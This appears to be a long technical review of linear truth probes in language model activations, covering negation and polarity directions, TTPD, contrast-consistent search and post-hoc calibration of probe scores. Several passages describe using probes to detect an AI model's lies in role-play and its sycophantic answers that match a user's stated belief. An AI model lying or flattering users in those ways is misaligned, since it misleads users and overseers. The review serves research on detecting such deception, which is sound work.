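The simplest check of whether a probe handles "and" and "or" correctly would join the same two parts once with each word, then classify both statements with one threshold. A probe that only sums the scores of the parts fails, because when one part is true and the other false, it gives the same score to the conjunction, which is false, and the disjunction, which is true. A probe can pass if the word "or" adds a constant to the score. For example, if the sums are 2 for two true parts, 0 for one and −2 for none, adding 2 to every disjunction and placing the threshold at 1 classifies all the statements correctly. This would be a legitimate way to handle the connective, since the score would then depend on the word that joins the parts.

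Exclusive statements are a stricter test. A statement of this kind, such as "Exactly 1 of the following cities is in France: Paris, Lima", is true when exactly one part is true and false when both or neither are. If a probe's score is the sum of the scores for the parts, true statements fall in the middle, with false ones on either side. If the two kinds of false statement are equally common, AUROC is 0.5, and adding a constant or changing the threshold can't improve it. A probe could succeed only if the language model had combined the parts in some way other than addition.

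Testing compounds with negated parts would show whether the polarity problem persists in them. The example in the section on truth directions used a layer where t_P is longer than t_G, and a probe that gave true affirmative statements a score of +4 and true negated ones −2.3. If that probe scored a conjunction by adding the scores of its parts, the true statement "It is the case both that Paris is not in Egypt and that Lima is not in Chile" would score −4.6, a probability of 0.01. The same probe would rank the usual all-affirmative conjunctions perfectly, so good results on those conjunctions don't show that a probe can handle compounds containing "not".

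Nested statements can be used to check a probe's coherence without truth labels. "It is not the case that both A and B" means the same as "either not A or not B", as long as "or" includes the case where both parts are true. A coherent probe must therefore give the two sentences the same probability, whatever A and B are, though a well-calibrated probe could give them somewhat different ones.

Conditionals are harder to label. In elementary logic, "If Paris is in Kenya, then Lima is in Peru" is true because its first part is false. Many English speakers would call it false or meaningless. A language model trained on ordinary text might follow either convention, so researchers would have to find out which one it uses before they could tell whether a probe had made an error or the label followed a different convention from the model.

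## Training probes on statements and their negations

Affirmative statements alone can't separate t_G from t_P, but adding negated ones can. In the formula from Bürger and colleagues, true statements average t_G + t_P if they are affirmative and t_G − t_P if they are negated. With equal numbers of each, the true statements average t_G and the false ones −t_G, so t_P cancels from the weights of a mass-mean probe:

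θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = 2 t_G.

A few negations are not enough. If a share q of the training statements is affirmative, and half of the statements of each polarity are true, the weights are

θ = 2 [t_G + (2q − 1) t_P].

When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated company sentences, negations made up about 3% of the training data, which would leave 93% of t_P in the weights. Their probe was a neural network, so the formula applies only loosely, but it helps explain why accuracy on negated facts stayed at 60% or below. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where t_P has 3.8 times the squared length of t_G, more than 37% of the training statements would have to be negated just to stop the inversion, assuming t_P and t_G are at right angles.

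The labels also need balancing. If 60% of the affirmative statements were true but only 40% of the negated ones, "not" would predict falsehood, and the weights would include part of the displacement between the two forms. Writing each fact in all four versions (affirmative or negated, true or false) prevents this. Even then, t_P can still affect the scores, although it disappears from the weights. Unless t_G and t_P are at right angles, the scores of true and false statements will be further apart in one polarity than in the other.

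### Adding negated city statements

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on "cities" alone and on "cities" plus "neg_cities", then compared their accuracy on the other datasets. Adding the negations raised average accuracy, and most of the gain came from "neg_sp_en_trans", the negated Spanish translations. The formula predicts that the gain would come from negated statements, because t_P doesn't lower accuracy on affirmative ones.

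The benefit seems to come from pairing statements with their opposites, not simply from training on sentences that contain "not". Adding "smaller_than" to "larger_than" also improved accuracy on the other datasets, although neither of those two sets contains the word. Because each dataset is centred, these accuracies exclude most offset errors. In LLaMA-2-70B, for reasons that remain unexplained, the mass-mean probe trained on both city sets performed poorly, although the one trained on both comparison sets did well.

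They also repeated their intervention experiment, in which they shift the model's activations along a probe's direction. A later version of the paper gives these effects for mass-mean probes, where 1 means that the model's verdict reverses fully:

| Training data | LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | LLaMA-2-13B, true to false | LLaMA-2-70B, false to true | LLaMA-2-70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
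| cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| cities + neg_cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| larger_than | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| larger_than + smaller_than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

For a mass-mean probe, the added vector equals μ⁺ − μ⁻, which is 2(t_G + t_P) for "cities" and 2t_G for the two city sets together. The shift without t_P works better in all four comparisons, even though the test statements are affirmative. This suggests that the model's true/false output depends on t_G but little on t_P, although averaging over two datasets may also have removed other unwanted features.

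Marks and Tegmark were surprised that adding "smaller_than" weakened the intervention in LLaMA-2-13B while making the probe more accurate. The likely reason is that the two comparison sets have roughly opposite truth directions in that model, so averaging them leaves a short vector. A short vector can rank statements well, because ranking depends only on direction, but adding it to the activations barely changes them. In LLaMA-2-70B the two directions agree, so little cancels, and the intervention works about as well with both sets as with one.

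### TTPD

Bürger and colleagues turned their two-direction analysis into a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). They train it on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, in four steps:

1. Fit t_G by least squares, together with t_P, after subtracting each dataset's mean.
2. Train a logistic regression to tell affirmative from negated statements. Its weights give a polarity direction **p**.
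3. Project each activation onto t_G and **p**, which reduces 4,096 numbers to two.
4. Train a second logistic regression on those two numbers to predict whether the statement is true.

TTPD adjusts the threshold along t_G using the polarity direction **p**, which, unlike t_P, is unrelated to truth. Suppose true and false affirmative statements lie at +1 and −1 along t_G, while true and false negated statements lie at +3 and +1. No threshold on t_G separates true statements from false ones, because true affirmative and false negated statements are both at +1. If affirmative statements lie at +1 along **p** and negated ones at −1, adding each statement's two positions and subtracting 1 gives +1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one.

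TTPD is still a linear probe, since its score is a weighted sum of the activations with weights αt_G + β**p**. Ordinary logistic regression could in principle find the same weights, but it fits 4,097 parameters to the truth labels at once, while TTPD's last step fits only three.

TTPD discards t_P, although t_P also contains information about truth. In the formula, a statement's position along t_P is τp, so multiplying it by the polarity p recovers τ. This would give a classifier a second measurement of truth, but a linear classifier cannot multiply two projections. Bürger and colleagues therefore suggest that a non-linear classifier might do better.

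"Truth is Universal" compares TTPD with three other methods, all trained on both affirmative and negated statements. One of the three, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses no truth labels. For the test on unseen topics, each method was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. All figures are accuracies for LLaMA3-8B, with the standard deviation over training runs on different random samples.

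| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | Mass-mean | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen topics | 93.9 ± 0.2% | 94.6 ± 0.7% | 92.2 ± 0.4% | 84.8 ± 6.4% |
| larger_than | 98 ± 1% | 90 ± 15% | not given | not given |
| smaller_than | 99 ± 1% | 92 ± 11% | not given | not given |
| Role-play replies | 93.8 ± 1.5% | 79 ± 8% | 90.5 ± 1.5% | 73 ± 12% |

TTPD outperforms logistic regression when the form of the statement changes, but not on unseen topics. On the number comparisons, logistic regression averages 90% or more, but its large standard deviations mean that some training samples produce a much worse probe.

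The role-play test differs most from the training data. The model plays, for example, an estate agent selling a house with termites, and the probe classifies its reply as a lie or as truthful. TTPD correctly classified 91% of the 49 clear lies, compared with only 57% for logistic regression. Most of the difference comes from the probes' directions rather than their thresholds. Lies and truthful replies separate almost perfectly along t_G (AUROC about 1.00), while the logistic regression direction has an AUROC of about 0.86. TTPD's errors came mainly from a threshold that didn't transfer to the role-play data.

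The probes could have detected the incentive to lie instead of the lie itself, since the model mostly lied when it had an incentive. TTPD correctly classified 82% of the honest replies the model gave despite an incentive to lie. This is evidence against that explanation, but there were only six such replies.

Bao and colleagues left TTPD out of their main experiments for two reasons. First, probes trained on affirmative statements transfer better to negations in more capable models, so they expect t_A and t_G to align in those models and TTPD to lose its advantage. Second, they tried TTPD in Llama-3.1-8B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and in several other settings, and its outputs and calibration curve resembled those of a mass-mean probe.

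The resemblance is expected because a mass-mean probe trained on balanced data already points along t_G. TTPD adds only a correction for polarity, which matters little if the test set contains few negations. The mass-mean probe's accuracy is also only 1.7 points below TTPD's on unseen topics and 3.3 points below on the role-play replies. A balanced mass-mean probe is therefore a reasonable, simpler substitute.

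The argument from capability is weaker. If t_A and t_G align, negated training data become less necessary, but affirmative and negated statements may still need different thresholds. The alignment was also incomplete in the model used for the comparison, where probes trained on affirmative statements beat chance on only four of six topics.

### Training without truth labels

CCS comes from Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt (2022), who introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The researcher supplies pairs of opposite statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", but not which of the two is true. The probe gives the affirmative statement a probability p⁺ and the negated one p⁻, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

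(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the probe's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. Without the second term, the confidence loss, a probe could bring the loss to zero by outputting 0.5 every time.

| p⁺ and p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
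| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows show why CCS probabilities are poor estimates of confidence. A probe that outputs 0.60 and 0.40 for a statement and its negation can always lower its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, however uncertain the language model is. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that CCS could at best reveal which statements a model accepts, not how strongly. The loss also stays the same if the two scores in every pair are swapped, so it doesn't determine which score means "true". Researchers choose the more accurate of the two labellings afterwards, so accuracy can't fall below 50%.

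A probe can also reach a loss of zero by detecting "not". If it gives every affirmative statement 1 and every negated one 0, its scores are perfectly consistent and confident. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalise the activations of affirmative and negated statements separately, subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

The two-direction formula shows what CCS can then achieve. After centring, an affirmative statement with truth value τ has the activation τ(t_G + t_P). Its negation has the opposite truth value and the opposite polarity, so its activation is τ(−t_G + t_P). With weights w and no constant, the scores are

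τ(w·t_G + w·t_P) and τ(−w·t_G + w·t_P).

The two probabilities add up to 1 only if the scores are exact opposites, which requires w·t_P = 0. The consistency loss therefore removes the influence of t_P, much as balanced labels do, and the confidence loss favours a large w·t_G. This works only if exactly one statement in each pair is true and truth is the easiest to find of the features that change sign under negation.

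The accuracy of CCS probes varies widely. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies above 80% on many datasets, but only 62.1% for GPT-J, the one decoder-only model they tested. Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on LLaMA-30b, which is also decoder-only, using factual sentences or sentences about companies, each paired with its negation. The losses were low, but accuracy was close to chance, at 50% to 57%.

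| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average probability, affirmative | Average probability, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |

Only about half of the statements in each group are true, so the probes at layers 56 and 60 had learned to detect negation despite the normalisation. The probe at layer 52 achieved a low loss in some other way.

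These probes had a hidden layer of 100 neurons, which probably made the shortcut easier. Subtracting each group's mean gives both groups the same average score on any linear probe, so a linear probe could hardly average 0.99 on one group and 0.01 on the other. A network with a hidden layer can still use other differences between the groups, such as their shapes.

Linear CCS probes have done better. Marks and Tegmark paired "cities" with "neg_cities" and "larger_than" with "smaller_than", and in their larger models CCS was about as accurate as logistic regression. In Bürger and colleagues, CCS was 84.8% accurate on unseen topics, far above chance, though the standard deviation of 6.4 points suggests that it still finds a worse direction in some runs. Both teams used simpler statements than Levinstein and Herrmann and read from earlier layers, so the type of probe may not be the only reason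 for the better results.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a low CCS loss can't by itself show that a probe has found truth. For any yes/no property h of the underlying fact, such as whether it concerns a European city (h = 1 for yes, 0 for no), a probe could output p⁺ = h for the affirmative statement and p⁻ = 1 − h for its negation. The consistency loss is then (1 − h − (1 − h))² = 0 and the confidence loss is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0. These are the lowest possible losses, even though the probe in this example detects only whether the city is European.

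The proof assumes that a probe can compute these outputs, which a linear probe often can't. "The city of Paris is in France" and its negation are both about a European city. If the activations represent that property in the same way for both sentences, a linear probe that relies on it gives them similar scores instead of opposite ones. To give opposite scores, the probe needs a feature that changes sign when "not" is added. Truth is such a feature, but so is widespread belief, since people who believe a statement usually reject its negation.

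Levinstein and Herrmann show that the problem goes beyond this loss. For any statement x and any property P, the probability of "x is true and has P" and the probability of "x is false or lacks P" add to 1. Scores can therefore obey the rules of probability while tracking "true and commonly believed" instead of truth. Labelled statements can rule out some of these alternatives, especially if they include true statements that most people disbelieve.

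### Polarity-Aware CCS

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, use CCS to check whether a probe's scores stay consistent when a statement changes polarity. Their statements are safe or harmful rather than true or false. Each safe statement has a harmful counterpart, such as a stereotype about a social group, and they add "Yes" or "No" to each. The CCS loss compares the "Yes" and "No" versions, while two new metrics compare the safe and harmful statements. With S for safe and H for harmful, these are

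Polar Consistency = ½ [(S_yes − H_no)² + (S_no − H_yes)²] × sign(S_yes − H_yes) × sign(H_no − S_no)

Contradiction Index = S_yes × H_yes + S_no × H_no

A coherent probe gives "Yes" after the safe statement about the same score as "No" after the harmful one, so Polar Consistency should be close to zero. A negative value means that the probe's preference between the two statements depends on whether "Yes" or "No" follows. The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The paper illustrates the metrics with simulated scores:

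| Case | S_yes | S_no | H_yes | H_no | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Prefers the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradictory | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| No clear polarity | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Neither metric shows which statement the probe scores higher, as the first two rows illustrate. The row without clear polarity has the lowest Contradiction Index, and a probe that output 0 four times would get a perfect 0 on both metrics. The metrics are therefore useful only alongside accuracy, which the paper also reports. The paper doesn't treat the scores as classical probabilities or test their calibration.

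Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion weights, including versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma. One dataset has 622 pairs of opposing statements, some formed with "not" and others by rewording. Another has 625 pairs that differ only by "not". The word occurs in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so guessing from its presence alone would be only about 53% accurate.

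A control dataset replaces every "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". If a probe relied only on an extra token, the replacement should make little difference. In the larger models, the control changed Polar Consistency by 0.27 and the Contradiction Index by 0.32 on average, whereas the two meaningful datasets differed from each other by only 0.03 and 0.07. The analysis covers only layers where accuracy reached 62.5% on one of the groups compared, so it describes the layers where CCS works. On the two meaningful datasets, accuracy exceeded that level in 52% of layers in the larger models and 19% in the smaller ones.

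The control is good evidence that the meaning of "not" affects the scores. It doesn't establish the same for factual statements, because a model can separate harmful from safe language without representing which claims are true.

### Poor transfer with a shared direction

A single direction can work for two training sets even when a probe trained on one transfers poorly to the other. In the earlier calculation, the affirmative and negated truth directions were 126° apart, and a probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.02 on negated ones. Under the same assumptions, the direction halfway between the two, 63° from each, has an AUROC of 0.95 on both kinds of statement. A probe can find this direction only if it is trained on both kinds together.

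Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found this pattern across different kinds of truth and lying. They probed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical claims. They also built two sets of lies. In the sycophantic set, the model changes its answer to match a user's stated belief. In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as the lie.

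Probes trained on any of the five kinds of claim transferred well to the other four but poorly to the two sets of lies, where their AUROC was about 0.55. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set, whose labels are the opposite of literal truth, had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary claims, which resembles the reversal under negation. One linear probe trained on all the sets together did well on every set, about as well as the best separate probes.

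Ying and colleagues therefore propose that general and specific truth directions coexist. To find other general directions, they removed the jointly trained direction from the activations and trained again, which gave five perpendicular directions that all worked across the sets. After removing the general directions, they found others that worked on one kind of statement but performed close to chance on the rest.

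They also report that a similarity measure between probe directions predicts transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine):

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This expression is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B was trained on that kind of data and classifies it almost perfectly, probe A will rank the statements well whenever its scores correlate with B's. The close fit is therefore less surprising than it looks, and it doesn't explain why some directions agree and others don't.

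A direction trained jointly on several datasets may work on all of them but be a combination of narrow directions that fails on the next kind of statement. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility after an intervention in Llama-3.1-8B, where most specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones and the general direction slightly reduced it. Their general direction had to cover sycophancy as well as facts, so this result doesn't contradict Marks and Tegmark's success with a direction trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities. But a probe trained on affirmative and negated statements still needs testing on other forms of statement.

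### Negation without "not"

The negated training sets use only "not" and its contractions, a narrow part of English negation. The German translations in Bürger and colleagues add slightly to this range by including "nicht" and "keinen" ("no", as in "fire needs no oxygen"). TTPD, trained only on English, was on average a few percentage points less accurate on German, but that average covers affirmative sentences as well as negated ones.

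These sets don't test several common forms:

- **"It is false that Paris is in Egypt."** This has the same truth value as "Paris is not in Egypt", but the negation comes at the start and the sentence ends exactly like an affirmative one. A polarity direction learned from "not" might miss it. TTPD could then rank such sentences correctly but apply the wrong threshold.
- **"It is not the case that Paris is not in France."** The two negations cancel, so a probe that reacts to the presence of "not" would treat an affirmative claim as a negated one.
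- **"The mayor denies that Paris is in France."** The truth of this sentence depends on what the mayor said, not on where Paris is. Flipping the label of the inner claim would be a mistake.
- **"The witness is unhappy."** The prefix "un-" often creates an opposite rather than a strict negation. A witness can be neither happy nor unhappy, so both statements can be false, and the two probabilities need not add up to 1. Training CCS on such pairs would enforce a rule that doesn't apply.

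A probe that works on statements negated with "not" may not work on these forms. Researchers could test this by writing the same facts in each form, scoring them with a probe whose training negations all use "not", and reporting AUROC and calibration separately for each form.

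## Turning scores into probabilities for each form of statement

A probe can rank statements of every form correctly and still give wrong probabilities, because each form may need its own conversion from score to probability. For a statement of form f (affirmative, negated, conjunction and so on) with probe score s, a simple conversion is

probability = σ(a_f s + b_f).

The slope a_f sets how quickly the probability changes with the score, and the offset b_f moves the point where it crosses 0.5. A probe trained only on affirmative statements in effect applies a slope of 1 and an offset of 0 to every form of statement. The table shows the results for invented scores. Half the statements in each row are true, and all the true ones share one score, as do all the false ones.

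| Form | Scores (true, false) | Probabilities (true, false) | AUROC | Accuracy | Brier score | Slope and offset needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 4, −4 | 0.98, 0.02 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.0003 | 1, 0 |
| Shifted | 10, 2 | 1.00, 0.88 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.39 | 1, −6 |
| Compressed | 1, −1 | 0.73, 0.27 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.07 | 4, 0 |
| Inverted | −2, 2 | 0.12, 0.88 | 0 | 0% | 0.78 | −2, 0 |
| Flat | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | none works |

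The last column gives the values that would restore probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. The shifted form has an offset error, so the probe classifies every false statement as true even though its AUROC is perfect. In the compressed form, AUROC and accuracy are both perfect, and only a calibration measure shows that the probabilities are too close to 0.5.

### What determines the slope and offset

Real scores scatter. Suppose the true statements of a form have scores normally distributed around m_T and the false ones around m_F, both with variance v, and a share π of the statements is true. The correct values are then

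a_f = (m_T − m_F) / v,  b_f = −a_f (m_T + m_F)/2 + ln(π / (1 − π)).

When false statements score higher on average, m_T − m_F is negative and so is the slope. When the two averages are equal, the slope is zero and the correct probability for every statement is π, the share of statements that are true.

Reversing the sign of an inverted probe's scores fixes the ranking but not necessarily the probabilities. In *Represented but misread*, probes trained on affirmative city statements scored true negated statements below false ones, on average by 1.28 standard deviations in the base version of OLMo 2 and 1.43 in that of Apertus. If the scores are normally distributed, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of 0.18 and 0.16, and the correct log-odds slope for OLMo 2 is −1.28 per standard deviation. If the same probe separated affirmative statements by 4 standard deviations, their slope would be 4. A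 negated statement one standard deviation above the midpoint would then get a probability of 0.98 from the affirmative slope and 0.02 if we only reversed the sign, while the correct probability is 0.22.

The last term of b_f matters because researchers usually build test sets in which half the statements are true, and ordinary text may not have that balance. If two independent claims are each true half the time, their conjunction is true a quarter of the time and their disjunction three quarters. Changing the probe's direction cannot correct for this difference. If a probe calibrated on a half-true set gives a statement 0.9, the corrected probability should be 0.75 for a conjunction and 0.96 for a disjunction.

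### Thresholds that fail on a new topic

TTPD, the classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on t_G, gives the clearest example of an offset error. It misclassified about 200 statements in the "cities" set, all of them false, such as "The city of Bijie is in Indonesia." t_G separated the true and false statements in that set perfectly (AUROC 1.0), so some threshold would have classified them all correctly. The set has 1,496 statements, half of them false. If the count of errors covers the whole set, accuracy was about 87%, and about 21% of the statements TTPD classified as true were false.

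The same error occurred in "neg_cities" and "neg_sp_en_trans". For example, TTPD accepted the false statements "The city of Kalininskiy is not in Russia" and "The Spanish word 'ola' does not mean 'wave'". Polarity probably does not fully explain the error, because TTPD already adjusts its threshold for polarity and both the affirmative and negated city statements scored too high. More likely, statements about cities lie further along t_G than statements about the topics in the training data. If so, the offset depends on topic as well as form, and one offset for all negated statements would be too coarse.

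TTPD's errors on statements about inventors had a different cause. The direction didn't separate true statements from false ones, so no new threshold could fix errors on statements like "Ernesto Blanco did not live in the U.S." (false) and "Gideon Sundback did not live in the U.S." (true).

Logistic regression made both kinds of error too, but its direction failed more often and its threshold less often, as in the role-play test.

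Bürger and colleagues suggest that the order of learning explains the difference. Logistic regression fits direction and threshold together, whereas TTPD fits the direction first, which they think gives a direction that transfers better but makes a good threshold harder to find. This is plausible because TTPD subtracts each dataset's mean before it fits t_G, which keeps differences between topics from distorting the direction but doesn't make the topics share a threshold. Logistic regression can adjust its weights until one threshold suits all the training topics, but this adjustment may hurt the ranking on new data.

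Results from a related task don't fit this hypothesis well. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) tests probes for whether a question is answerable, using three training sets for each of two models, a Qwen and a Gemma. Logistic regression ranked examples perfectly within each scenario in all six cases. But at the training threshold, its balanced accuracy was lower than that of a difference-of-means probe in five of the six. In one Qwen case it was 0.638, against 0.819 for the difference-of-means probe, so fitting the direction and threshold together did not produce a threshold that transferred.

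Choosing a new threshold on other scenarios raised the accuracy from 0.638 to 0.898. The ranking within every scenario was perfect, so a separate threshold for each scenario would have raised it to 1.0. The remaining errors must therefore come from differences in offset between scenarios. City statements may differ from other topics in the same way.

### How centring hides offset errors

Many researchers remove offset errors before testing, so their published results can't show them. Marks and Tegmark, for example, centre their data, which makes sense for a study of directions. In the shifted form from the table, the average score is 6, and subtracting it turns scores of 10 and 2 into 4 and −4. This makes the probabilities exactly right, but only because half of the statements are true. When the proportion is different, subtracting the average creates a new error.

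| Share of true statements in the batch | Average score | Probability for true statements | Probability for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 8.4 | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 0.69 | 0.0007 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 0.50 | – |

A single statement is its own average, so centring gives it a score of 0 and a probability of 0.5, whether it is true or false. Centring also fails on a batch that mixes forms, because subtracting the common average leaves each form displaced from the others. It therefore works only on a batch of statements of one known form, about half of them true.

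Marks and Tegmark adjust one of their baselines in a similar way. When they ask a language model directly whether statements are true, they choose the threshold so that the model labels half of them TRUE, which adds a few percentage points of accuracy. They call this prompting "calibrated", but they only adjust the threshold and don't test whether the probabilities match how often the statements are true.

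The probes in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* also have no offset, and the paper evaluates them only by AUROC. Although they transfer well to negated statements in middle layers, using a threshold could still label every negated statement true. The slope is just as uncertain, because it depends on how long the probe is trained and how strongly large weights are penalized.

TTPD's accuracy is a stricter test because TTPD classifies each new statement from its own activation, without using the mean of the test set. This makes TTPD's offset errors visible.

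Someone with a single statement could still remove part of the offset by also scoring its negation and subtracting one score from the other. If all statements about cities score 3 too high, the difference between the scores of "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" is unaffected. Any constant gap between affirmative and negated statements would remain, but one could estimate it from training data on other topics. This works only if the topic shifts affirmative and negated scores equally. The errors in "cities" and "neg_cities" at least go in the same direction, but Bürger and colleagues didn't test the method.

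### Repairing the probabilities after training

Post-hoc calibration leaves the probe unchanged and fits a second, much smaller function that maps the probe's scores to probabilities, using labelled statements that weren't in the probe's training data. There are three common methods.

*Platt scaling* fits the slope and offset in σ(a s + b) by logistic regression on the scores. If the labelled statements all have the same form, the fit gives that form's a_f and b_f. On an inverted form, the fitted slope is negative, which corrects the inversion. On a flat form, the slope is close to zero, and every statement gets a probability roughly equal to the share of labelled statements that are true. On perfectly separated statements, the best-fitting slope is infinite, so researchers need to limit it. Classifying a hundred statements without an error doesn't justify a probability of 0.9999, since an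 error rate of up to about 3% would still be plausible.

*Isotonic regression* sorts the statements by score and, without assuming an S-shaped curve, fits the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities closest to the labels. It averages neighbouring labels wherever the probabilities would otherwise fall as the score rises. If four statements in order of rising score are false, true, false and true, their probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Because the method is so flexible, it needs a lot of data. With only the eight statements in the first section's table, it would output exactly 0 for the false ones and exactly 1 for the true ones. On a fully inverted form, it averages all the labels and gives every statement the same probability, the fraction of statements that are true, unless the researcher specifies a decreasing sequence.

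*Temperature scaling* divides every score by one positive number T, so the probability is σ(s/T). This changes the slope but not its sign, and a score of 0 always gives 0.5. For the shifted form, where true statements score 10 and false ones score 2, the best T is about 5. The probabilities become 0.88 for true statements and 0.60 for false ones. The probability for false statements is less overconfident than before, but it is still above 0.5.

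| Method | Offset error | Inversion | Flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | repairs it | repairs it with a negative slope | removes overconfidence only |
| Isotonic regression | repairs it | outputs a constant, unless fitted as decreasing | removes overconfidence only |
| Temperature scaling | can't repair it | can only push probabilities towards 0.5 | removes overconfidence only |

If the scores for a form don't separate true statements from false ones, none of the methods can fix that. The repairs in the table require labelled statements of the same form. A Platt fit on affirmative statements has a positive slope, so if false statements score higher than true ones in another form, applying that fit will still give the false ones higher probabilities. A system that processes text with mixed forms must also identify each statement's form before it can choose the right slope and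 offset.

TTPD adjusts the offset for polarity but not the slope, so it is a compromise between one conversion for all statements and a separate one for each form. If true and false statements are further apart in one polarity than in the other, with similar scatter in both, the shared slope will be too steep for one polarity or too shallow for the other.

*Calibrated Contrast-Consistent Search*, a Stanford student project by Tao, McCann and Calero Forero, tested two of these repairs on CCS, which trains without truth labels. The experiments used the DeBERTa language model and claims that a film review from IMDB is positive or negative. The figures are averages over 13 prompt wordings.

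| Method | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 86.1% | 0.107 |
| CCS with Platt scaling | 87.3% | 0.089 |
| CCS with isotonic regression | 72.1% | 0.155 |
| Logistic regression (trained with labels) | 93.0% | 0.055 |

Inverted probes may explain the poor isotonic result better than the causes Tao and colleagues give, which are overfitting and the S-shaped relation between scores and frequencies. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, including an S-shaped one, but not a falling one. The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so some probes may score false statements higher than true ones. Platt scaling corrects such a probe with a negative slope, while isotonic regression gives it a constant near 0.5, with an accuracy of about 50% and a Brier score of 0.25. If this happened for about 41% of the prompts, accuracy would fall from Platt's 87.3% to 72%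 and the Brier score would rise from 0.089 to 0.155, which match the measured values. This is still a conjecture, because the paper gives only averages.

Calibrating a probe with labels from a different dataset can give worse results than using no labels. When Tao and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on the yes/no questions in BoolQ and applied it to the film reviews, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 71.5% and the Brier score rose from 0.113 to 0.192. Fitting it on the film reviews and applying it to BoolQ made almost no difference. The slope and offset, like the probe's direction, may therefore not transfer to another dataset.

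### Published calibration measurements

Bao and colleagues report some of the most extensive calibration measurements for truth probes. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative and negated statements, then measured ECE and Brier scores on question answering and summarization, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They report only AUROC for negated and compound statements, so they don't show how well the probes are calibrated on statements containing "not", "and" or "or".

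On the question-answering tasks that rely on the model's own knowledge, a linear support vector machine had the best accuracy and calibration. This kind of probe separates the classes with the widest margin and doesn't output probabilities, so Bao and colleagues converted its scores into probabilities with Platt scaling, fitted by five-fold cross-validation on the training statements. They attribute its good calibration partly to this step, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect because the other three probes had no such step.

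They then used this probe to filter the model's answers to trivia questions, accepting those it gave a probability above 0.5. Overall, 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct, so it accepted about 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones. An offset error could explain these figures, but so could a perfectly calibrated probe, if the accepted answers had an average probability of 0.64 and the rejected ones 0.20. Telling which explanation is right would require the average probability in each group.

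An earlier paper, *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), compared linear probes with the models' own answers on BoolQ, science exam questions (SciQ) and short factual claims (CREAK). The probes for GPT-J were more accurate than the model's answers by 0.7 percentage points on BoolQ, 4.5 on SciQ and 20.6 on CREAK. In a calibration plot, the probes' probabilities matched their accuracy well. The model's own probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on SciQ and poorly calibrated on the other two.

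Liu and colleagues conclude that in many cases the probes outperform the model's own answers because they are better calibrated on uncertain answers, not because they give more correct answers with high confidence. When the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, the probe often gives an uncertain score. This supports reading a probe's output as a probability, but the conditions favoured the probes, which were trained on labelled examples from the same dataset as the test, while the model answered without any training on the task. After fine-tuning on the same kind of data, GPT2-XL's own answers were more accurate than the probe's on SciQ and CREAK, but not on BoolQ.

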